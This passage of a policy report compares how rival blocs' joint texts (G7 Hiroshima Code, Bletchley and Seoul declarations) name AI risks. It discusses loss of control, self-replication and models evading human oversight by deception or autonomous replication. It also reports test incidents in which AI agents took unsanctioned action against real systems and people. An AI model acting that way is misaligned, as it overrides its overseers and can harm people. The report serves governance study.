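# Which AI risks rival geopolitical blocs agree on

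## The blocs, the documents and how to read them

Since 2023, governments that compete with one another in trade, technology and arms have endorsed joint texts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some come from the G7, a group of rich allied democracies. Others come from BRICS, a forum that includes China and Russia, from the United Nations General Assembly, and from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The United States and China have also made a few statements of their own. Almost none of these texts are legally binding, but they are the best written record of which dangers rival governments will name together, and a future AI treaty would probably have to build on them.

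The United States and China matter most here. Their developers build most of the strongest general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task), while the risks fall on everyone, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable of these models at a given time.

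### The blocs

A bloc is a group of states that usually coordinate their positions. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The other six countries are all treaty allies of the United States, so a phrase in a G7 text is not evidence of what China or Russia would accept.

BRICS is a looser bloc, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and its membership has roughly doubled since the start of 2024. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became full members in January 2024 and Indonesia joined them a year later, according to *BRICS 2025*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Nine other states, including Malaysia and Nigeria, became partner countries at the same time as Indonesia joined. Sources disagree on whether Saudi Arabia is a member.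 The news agency IANS, in *India plays key role as BRICS shapes an inclusive global order* (2026), counts it among eleven members, which together have 49.5 per cent of the world's population and 40 per cent of its economic output. The investment firm Franklin Templeton, in *Can India make BRICS relevant*, counts ten, because the Saudi government accepted its invitation but has been "considering" membership ever since. Saudi Arabia's consent to a BRICS text is therefore less certain than that of the other members.

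The BRICS members don't agree on much in foreign policy either. Franklin Templeton points to the conflict between Iran and the UAE, which put two members on opposite sides of a war. Before the September meeting in Delhi, Outlook Business warned in *BRICS Summit 2026* that the fighting in West Asia could make a common political position hard to maintain. A BRICS declaration on AI is a compromise among these governments, so it would be a mistake to read it as China's view.

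India chaired BRICS and hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, and it also works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a security grouping. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) describes a government trying to stay on good terms with Washington inside a forum where China, Russia and Iran pursue more openly anti-Western aims. According to DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* (2026), India had to welcome Iran without appearing to snub the United States. India therefore had good reason to prefer wording that offended nobody. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also have close security ties with Washington, whereas Brazil and South Africa, as Chatham House notes, have had very public disputes with it.

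The largest group is the United Nations, with 193 members, most of which belong to neither bloc. Many of them negotiate through the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often takes joint positions with China.

### The kinds of text

A summit declaration is a joint political statement of shared views. It is not legally binding, and a government that dislikes it can usually decline to sign. In a code of conduct, governments set out how companies that develop AI should behave, and following it is voluntary. A leaders' readout is one government's account of a conversation. Two governments' readouts of the same meeting can differ, so a point is safely common ground only if both report it.

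UN General Assembly resolutions have a more clearly defined procedural status. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), published by the UN training institute UNITAR, defines a resolution as the formal expression of the opinion or will of a UN organ. For most purposes, an Assembly resolution is a recommendation. A 1986 UN legal opinion reprinted in the guidelines states that these resolutions do not bind even the members that vote for them, except on the UN's own budget and administration. The Security Council can bind states, but under separate powers. The Assembly can, however, use a resolution to assign work to the UN Secretariat, which allows it to set up an expert panel or an annual meeting on AI without any state having to ratify an agreement.

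A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The leading example for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which the United States helped negotiate. Schwab and colleagues count eleven states from outside the Council that took part in the negotiation. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia, so neither China nor India was involved.

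### The weight of a verb

Diplomats choose verbs carefully, and the verb often matters more than the noun that follows it. Where a risk appears in a resolution also matters. According to the United Nations editorial manual, the preamble generally gives the considerations behind the text, while the operative part states the opinion of the body adopting it or the action to be taken, so a risk that appears only in the preamble is part of the background.

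To "note" a risk is about the weakest thing a government can do in a document short of leaving the risk out. In 2001 the UN General Assembly's budget committee asked the UN's Legal Counsel whether "taking note of" a report might mean agreeing with it. The Counsel answered (UNITAR also reprints the reply) that the phrase ordinarily expressed neither approval nor disapproval. But if a report proposed a course of action that needed the Assembly's decision and would cost no extra money, taking note of it without further comment authorised the action. Five months later the Assembly settled the question in *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), which reiterated that both are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval".

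A government that "recognises" a risk concedes that it exists but promises nothing. "Notes with concern" adds a judgement. Signatories use "encourages", "invites", "urges" and "calls upon" to ask for action, often from somebody else. They undertake to do something themselves only when they use verbs such as "decides", "commits" or "resolves", as when the signatories at Bletchley wrote that they "resolve" to work together on safe AI. Some of these undertakings, such as a promise to continue a dialogue, are easy to keep.

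There is no official ranking of these verbs by strength. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* lists 34 verbs that commonly open operative paragraphs, from "accepts" to "urges", in alphabetical order. The scale comes from diplomatic practice, and reasonable readers can disagree about the order of the verbs in the middle. A firmer test is whether the wording may oblige UN officials to estimate a cost. UNITAR gives examples of such wording, such as asking the Secretary-General for a new report or convening a working group, and every verb in those examples is either "requests" or "decides".

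### How consensus removes a phrase

Consensus means adoption without a vote. In the timeline that UNITAR reproduces, the sponsors of a UN resolution write a draft, sound out influential delegations, look for co-sponsors and present the text. Other members then propose amendments. Near the end, the text circulates under a "silence procedure", in which members treat it as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. A single delegation can break the silence by objecting, and the sponsors must then soften the disputed phrase, drop it, or give up consensus and go to a vote.

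When blocs disagree over wording, they usually bargain. Rebecca Webber Gaudiosi, who negotiated at the UN for close to ten years, writes in UNITAR's guide that where no solution pleases everybody, there is often "at least a mutually disagreeable one". For a contested risk, that tends to be a vaguer term, such as "serious" instead of "catastrophic", or "risks and challenges" instead of a named danger.

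The more signatories a text needs, the less likely a sharp phrase is to last. If each of *n* participants would accept a phrase with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the phrase survives with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.95, that is about 70 per cent among seven states, 57 per cent among eleven, and practically zero among 193. Real governments follow their blocs, so there are far fewer separate vetoes than states, and UN texts do contain contested language. The calculation therefore overstates the effect of size, but the direction is right.

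If the UN General Assembly cannot reach consensus, it can vote. Abstentions do not count towards the total, so an ordinary resolution passes with 97 votes if all 193 members vote for or against, and with fewer if some abstain. The sponsors can therefore keep a phrase that a great power dislikes, and a recorded vote shows which members objected. Summits, the G7 and BRICS cannot fall back on a vote. If agreement fails, the host can at most issue a statement in the chair's own name.

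The absence of a risk from a consensus text therefore does not show that the parties all believe the danger is unreal. One government may have blocked its inclusion, the drafters may have dropped it in exchange for something else, or nobody may have thought it belonged there.

### Misuse, loss of control and catastrophe

The scientific report that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit is the closest thing to an international dictionary for these risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest full edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from wide adoption across society).

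Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon. Governments have experience with this kind of problem because there is a human culprit to deter, arrest or sanction.

Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The propensity might come from a person's instructions or from misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active form from passive loss of control, in which people rely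 on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves.

The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite disagree sharply about the odds. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem first. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not yet cause such a scenario. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Overstepping in a test is not a permanent escape from control, but the topic is no longer purely hypothetical.

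When diplomats say "human control", they may mean control of nuclear weapons, of military action or of AI in general, and a government can accept one of these without the others. If two presidents agree that a human being must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, they are making a claim about their own chains of command. This does not mean they agree that AI systems might escape human control.

Catastrophic risk, in the ordinary sense, is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of societies. The phrase has no agreed technical meaning, and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues has no entry for it. It is a legal term in California, where SB 53, a 2025 act on frontier models, attaches duties to it. Schwab and colleagues report that it has no direct counterpart in the European Union's rules. The phrase describes how bad an outcome would be and leaves the cause open, so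 misuse and loss of control could both qualify, though signatories can name either one without calling it catastrophic.

The definitions in the safety report have some diplomatic standing, but they are scientific reference points that no state has signed. The 2026 list of countries with nominees on the report's advisory panel includes China and India but not the United States. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) does list an American nominee, from the Department of Commerce. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government.

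### Five questions and ten risks

Five questions make texts as different as a BRICS declaration and a UN resolution comparable.

- Do the signatories name the risk? A general reference to "risks" does not count. Silence is worth recording too: in their survey of national rules, Schwab and colleagues entered each confirmed absence as data, on the same footing as a provision they had found.
- Do they say how grave it is? "Catastrophic" or "existential" is a claim about scale, while "challenges" makes none.
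- Which rivals signed? The names of the United States and China under one sentence carry more information than those of seven allies.
- Is there an undertaking, and on whom does it fall? Schwab and colleagues found that most of the twenty jurisdictions they studied covered the same areas of AI governance, yet only 22 per cent of the provisions sat in binding law. Agreement on a subject is cheap by comparison with agreement on a duty.
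- Did the wording survive into the next text? Governments often start from their last agreed language, so a phrase that drops out may have met resistance, or a new host may have had other priorities.

The ten risks below recur in the negotiations or in the scientific reports behind them. The last two columns show whether each edition of the safety report has a section on that risk.

| Risk | What counts as naming it | Bengio, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
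|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | AI that helps people make or use such weapons | Yes, on biological and chemical weapons | Yes, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattack | AI that helps people break into or disrupt computer systems | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | People unable to correct, stop or oversee an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| AI in decisions on nuclear use | AI in the chain that leads to a launch order | No | No |
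| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets without further human input | No | No |
| Disinformation | AI-made falsehoods, or manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination and privacy | Biased decisions, or abuse of personal data | Yes | No |
| Jobs | Displacement of workers | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal access | Countries without the computing power, data or skills to use and build AI | Yes, on research and development | No |
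| Energy use | The electricity and other resources that AI consumes | Yes, under the environment | No |

Three subjects that have a section in the first edition have none in the second. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after wide consultation, they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a separate UN scientific panel. Unequal access is one of the three subjects, yet India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put it first in a foreword to the second edition, under the heading "Enabling equitable access to AI for all".

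Nuclear risks appear in two different rows. One covers misuse, such as AI helping a terrorist group build a bomb, which every nuclear power has an interest in preventing. The other covers the use of AI in a state's own launch decisions, where a promise restrains what the governments making it can do with weapons they already hold.

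## The G7 Hiroshima process: what one bloc says without its rivals

The G7's texts on AI are a useful control case because China and Russia are not members, so neither can have kept a risk out of them.

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7 and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) was spreading quickly. By 30 October the members had agreed principles and a code of conduct. The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed both in a joint statement and promised to keep them up to date. The Bletchley Declaration, which China also signed, followed within days. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, describes how the G7's digital ministers adopted a wider policy package around the two documents that December. It is the fullest independent account of how the process has worked.

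### Principles and code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have the same eleven headings, from testing for risks to protecting personal data. The Principles are short and meant for anyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the Code is more detailed and meant for developers. Under the heading on transparency, for instance, both documents call for a public report on each significant new release. Only the Code specifies what the report should contain, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

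The most important difference is under the first heading. The Principles ask organisations to identify, evaluate and mitigate "risks" without specifying which. The Code lists seven kinds of risk, so only the Code passes the test of naming them.

The governments committed to very little. They "commit to develop proposals" for tools to monitor whether organisations follow the Code. The stronger wording mostly applies to companies. On the list of risks, the G7 wrote that "organizations commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". A company makes this commitment only if it chooses to endorse the Code, and "as appropriate" gives it wide discretion.

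### The seven risks

The Code first lists the risk that advanced AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to develop, acquire or use, including for non-state groups. Three G7 members have nuclear weapons, but the Code does not address the use of AI in launch decisions.

The second item is offensive cyber capability, which covers systems that help people find weaknesses in software, exploit them or run an attack. For this item alone, the drafters added that the capabilities also have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

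The third item, headed health and safety, covers what may happen when AI systems interact with one another and use tools. The example is a capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The G7 did not specify whether a person or the system itself would interfere, so the item can cover both misuse and malfunction.

The Code then has a single line on models that make copies of themselves or train other models. Researchers treat self-replication as one of the capabilities that could make loss of control possible, because a system that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its operators had shut down the original. The G7 named the capability, but the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the Code.

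Two items deal with societal harm. One covers bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law, and the other covers threats to democratic values and human rights, with disinformation as an example. The last item is a chain reaction, in which one event has considerable negative effects on up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This is the largest harm the Code describes, and it falls short of catastrophic risk in the usual sense. The word "catastrophic" does not appear either, so the seven allies did not use the gravest language even when no rival was involved.

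What the G7 asks developers to do is nearly the same for every item. They should test for the risk with a mixture of internal and independent external methods, in secure environments and at several points, above all before release. They should document the tests and mitigate whatever they find. For anything more specific, one has to look among the Code's ten other actions:

- Against misuse, developers should watch for it after release, encourage outsiders to report flaws (through bounties, for example) and share information about attempts to get round safeguards. They should also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by outsiders and by their own staff.
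- Against disinformation, they should label AI-made content, with watermarks or by other means, where this is technically feasible.
- Against bias and breaches of privacy, they should manage the quality of their training data and stop systems from revealing confidential material.

The G7 asks for little on self-replication beyond the general testing and the sharing of information on dangerous capabilities, "intended or unintended". It called developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" unacceptable, but it set no threshold at which a developer has to stop and named nobody to judge whether one has been reached.

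### What the OECD checks

The monitoring tool, launched in February 2025, is a questionnaire based on the Code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote it at the G7's request, and companies publish their answers on the OECD's website. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that each company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list for acting inconsistently with its own report, but nobody routinely compares companies' conduct with their reports, so someone outside the OECD would probably have to notice the discrepancy.

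By the end of November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Meta did not file in 2025. Mistral AI, a leading French developer, was among more than fifty organisations that pledged to use the new version of the questionnaire when the OECD (2026) launched it in May, but it had not filed by the end of November. The number of French organisations reporting rose from none in 2025 to ten in 2026, when France chaired the G7, so the host country seems to make a difference. The register also includes reports from consultancies, the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI they cover.

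No Chinese or Russian organisation has filed a report. Participants must come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum) or a state that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Infosys, the Indian IT company, is the only organisation from a BRICS country that has filed.

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first reports that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" and are using increasingly sophisticated testing methods.

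Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 pages to 60. A table appended to the study lists Microsoft's as the longest and Anthropic's as 10 pages. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would help a reader judge whether the work had achieved anything.

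The questionnaire caused some of this. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites companies to say yes and describe their policies. But Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, with ample staff to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail and referred readers to documents the companies had chosen. Telecoms and IT services firms had little to say about frontier risks. Companies did report some internal benefits, such as finding gaps in their own procedures, but outsiders can't use the reports to confirm that a developer has kept to the Code.

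The OECD made its second version simpler, with different questions for companies that build models and those that deploy them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe it as still "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI. They also point out that the OECD still does not ask a company which risks it faces. This is an odd omission, since the tool monitors a code that lists risks in its first action, and it probably matters most for the risks that companies would rather not raise. Saeri and colleagues coded the public documents of 200 large companies and found that 85 per cent of the general-purpose AI developers among them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange,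 so the figures may not hold for them.

### The Friends Group

The G7 has also sought support from other governments. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. By March the number of countries had reached 66, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. At the G7 ministerial meeting in May, Japan argued for bringing in more developing countries, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

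About two-thirds of the UN's members are still outside the group, and China and Russia do not appear to have joined. Members need only support safe, secure and trustworthy AI in general and encourage their companies to report. They do not negotiate the Code's list of risks, so the size of the group is weak evidence that sixty-odd governments worry about models that copy themselves. The BRICS statements are a better guide to what China and Russia will accept, because both had a say in them.

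### From Kananaskis to Evian

The G7 leaders issued their next full text on AI, the *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025), at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. The problems it names are pressure on electricity grids, disruption of labour markets and the cultural industries, and the exclusion of poorer countries. It does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication. The leaders repeatedly commit to speeding up the adoption of AI in government and small businesses. In the statement, the Hiroshima process serves mainly to give those businesses enough trust in AI to buy it.

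A short leaders' statement has less room to name dangers than a code for engineers, so the comparison with 2023 is a little unfair. But the standard phrase can be compared directly. It was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in 2023 and became "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" at Kananaskis, where "safe" remained only in the title of an earlier plan that the leaders cited.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts the commitments made at each summit, found 47 on AI at Kananaskis, over a third of the summit's total. It describes a deliberate shift away from the emphasis on risk at Charlevoix in 2018, where 21 of 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. Donald Trump represented the United States at both summits, so his presence alone does not explain the change. The membership was also the same as in 2023, so the shift came from a change in what the seven governments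 wanted to write about rather than from any new signatory.

Some of the older language returned at ministerial level in May 2026. Meeting in Paris, the G7 (2026) digital ministers recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They dropped the word "nuclear", which had been part of the phrase in 2023, without giving a reason. They also left out the earlier reference to self-replication. The ministers described their approach to these risks as "pro-innovation" and mainly undertook to start discussions on making risk assessments easier to compare.

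Three weeks later, at Evian in France, the leaders adopted nine statements. Macron listed them in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), and none has AI as its subject. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has a paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders cited the rapid advance of frontier models and asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, with finance, productivity and jobs in mind. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph again omits catastrophic risk and loss of control.

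The leaders were more specific about children. In the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), they recognised that chatbots can undermine the well-being and safety of young users, and promised to work together on research and evaluations. Kenya, South Korea and three members of the other bloc, BRICS (Brazil, Egypt and India), also backed the call.

The leaders seem to have gone further in conversation than in their texts. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on access to frontier models and threats to national security. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide without notice. Dependence on American decisions had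 itself become a risk for the other six members.

Afterwards Macron announced plans for a platform for democracies to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about security, partly to keep such models "from falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". The G7 was willing to talk to China by video link that same month about global economic imbalances, but Macron's plan for frontier AI excluded China and treated governments like China's as part of the danger.

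## The Bletchley and Seoul summits: catastrophic risk named, first with China and then without

In November 2023, the British government had taken the opposite approach to Macron's when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed there that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later, in Seoul, ministers described some of the same dangers more precisely. China took part in those talks but did not sign the resulting statement.

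### Who agreed at Bletchley

The British government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), with a list of the countries represented. The list includes all seven G7 members, as well as China, India and Brazil, three of the five states then in BRICS, and Indonesia and the UAE, which have since joined. Six of today's eleven BRICS governments endorsed the declaration, if one counts Saudi Arabia, whose membership is uncertain. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

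Russia is missing, along with South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran. Ukraine took part. The hosts chose whom to invite, so Russia's absence is not evidence that it would have rejected the wording. Evidence of Russia's views has to come from texts it helped negotiate.

*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) describes how Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for cooperation from the same stage when their governments seemed to agree on very little else.

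### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The declaration has ten paragraphs. In the first two, the signatories praise what AI could do for health, education, food security and the climate, and affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible.

The third paragraph deals with risks in daily life. The signatories welcome the recognition that fairness, transparency, bias, privacy and several other matters need attention. They also "note the potential for unforeseen risks" from AI that manipulates content or generates deceptive content. "Note" is a neutral verb in UN usage, but the signatories end the paragraph by calling all these issues "critically important".

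The declaration's best-known language is in its fourth paragraph, on frontier AI. The signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the definition changes as the technology advances. They also include narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities, which could presumably cover a specialised biology model.

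They then give two sources of "substantial risks", intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second is a mild way to describe loss of control, since an "issue of control" could be anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is blunter, reporting that participants considered misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability "particularly pressing". A chair's summary needs nobody else's consent, which may be why "loss of control" appears there and not in the declaration.

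The signatories are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They do not mention weapons, whereas the G7's Hiroshima Code, published two days earlier, had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They give disinformation less prominence, citing it as an example of a risk that frontier systems may "amplify".

The signatories then warn of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which they trace to the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They give no probability and say only that such harm could happen. But every government that endorsed the sentence accepted that AI might do catastrophic damage that nobody intended, as well as harm caused deliberately by terrorists or criminals.

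Unintentional harm also includes ordinary accidents, such as a faulty system that brings down a power grid. A government could therefore endorse the sentence without believing that an AI system might escape human control. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) paraphrases the declaration as acknowledging potential catastrophic harm "from misuse or loss of control". This reading is reasonable, but it joins two sentences that the drafters kept separate and replaces "issues of control" with a stronger term.

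The word "catastrophic" is surprising here. Seven allies had just left it out of the Hiroshima Code, and a larger, more divided group whose members could each veto the wording would be expected to settle on something blander. The host's priorities probably explain part of this, since the UK had made a shared understanding of frontier risks the first of its five objectives for the summit. It also helped that the sentence requires nothing of its signatories, whereas every risk named in a code for developers comes with an expectation that somebody will act on it.

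The declaration does not mention nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons, job losses or AI's electricity use. According to the chair's summary, participants noted military use as a further risk, although it was not a main subject on either day.

### From recognising to resolving

The signatories use the verb "resolve" four times, always after the paragraph on frontier AI. They resolve to work together so that AI is safe and benefits everyone, and to intensify cooperation on frontier risks to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They also resolve to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety and to keep up a global dialogue on AI.

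None of this restrains a government, because the words "as appropriate" leave each signatory to decide whether to act at all. The signatories also say twice that policies or classifications of risk may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China and the United States can regulate quite differently and both be in line with the declaration. The research network is the most concrete of the four undertakings, because an observer could later check whether one existed.

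The signatories affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text does not ask developers to submit their models to anyone, although CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, summarises it as a call to submit models for safety testing.

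Participants had discussed stronger measures. The chair's summary lists suggestions that governments should treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves it safe and test models during training as well as afterwards, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The summit put off all these ideas until the meetings in South Korea and France.

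### The smaller group on the second day

A narrower group was already forming at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a plan agreed on the second day between ten countries (the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea), the EU and some leading AI companies. The governments planned to invest in their own capacity to test models, to have dangerous capabilities tested before and after release, and to develop shared methods. They would do so with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate".

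China had helped to describe the danger but was not in the group that planned to test for it. Hall and Ray report that Wu attended closed-door meetings of government leaders that day, although nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials were present on both days, but that the hosts had not invited them to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI.

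### Two texts at Seoul

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, and each session produced its own text. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both texts.

The ten countries and the EU that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley also agreed the leaders' text at Seoul, the Seoul Declaration. The leaders name few specific risks in it. They refer to a "broad range of risks" and to digital divides, and they give innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety. They support putting the Hiroshima Code into practice and undertake to "strive" for more cooperation on safety research. In an annex, they state a shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

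Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement, which covers risk in much more detail. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting round safeguards, by deceiving or manipulating people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

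This wording is more exact than "issues of control". A tester can look for each of these behaviours, for example by giving a model the means to copy itself to another computer and seeing whether it does. The ministers also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, a distinction Bengio and colleagues later built into their account of loss of control. The condition about human approval separates a model that copies itself on instruction from one that does so on its own. The Hiroshima Code had listed self-replication without any such condition.

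The ministers were similarly precise about weapons. The Bletchley Declaration referred to "biotechnology", but the ministers described models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Governments can easily accept this wording because the limit to non-state actors leaves out anything a state might do itself.

In other ways the statement is weaker than Bletchley's. It replaces "catastrophic" with "severe" in both passages, without defining the new term. It no longer names cyberattacks or disinformation as risks, although Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), reports that the ministers discussed disinformation in one of their sessions. The ministers also limit their recognised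 role in managing risk to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That phrase excludes secret military systems and, read strictly, models that a developer uses only in-house.

The ministers' verbs show where they were willing to make promises. In the part on safety, they "recognize", "acknowledge", "encourage" and "plan". They call themselves "committed" four times, always in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, for instance to AI education and to better access for small businesses. They use "resolve" once, about future scientific reports on AI risk.

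A UK government press release issued the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the ministers' statement sound firmer than it was. It said countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards" against systems that evade oversight. In the statement, the ministers only "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse or misalignment, including by working with developers.

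### Why China did not sign

CSIS reports that the organisers of the Seoul summit invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as they had at Bletchley. If so, China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, because it was not invited to the leaders' session. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, instead writes that China "refrained from signing" the declaration (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), which suggests that China had a choice.

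The Ministerial Statement is better evidence. The British press release confirms that China attended in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. Japan's ministry lists China among the main participants, but not among the countries that adopted the statement. MLex reported the same on the day in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). None of these accounts gives a reason.

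Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* calls the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as promoting a Western-centric view of AI governance. This is a guess, but it fits events since Bletchley. The ministers planned to cooperate through safety institutes, most of which belonged to a group that had twice met without China. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries, which Beijing may not have wanted to discuss with those countries.

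China is less likely to have objected to the subject of loss of control itself, since it had accepted a vaguer version of it at Bletchley. At the ministers' session, Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, called for international red lines. He cited a recent dialogue in Beijing at which Yoshua Bengio and other leading scientists had agreed on five. Two of these, deception and autonomous replication, are in the Ministerial Statement. Scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, but the topic was clearly open for discussion in Beijing.

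Brazil and Ireland, like China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. Ireland, an EU member, is unlikely to have had a geopolitical objection, so a country's absence can have an ordinary explanation. That is less plausible for China, which attended the meeting. Whatever its reason, China had not given up on the summits, since it signed the next declaration in Paris.

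### What the companies promised

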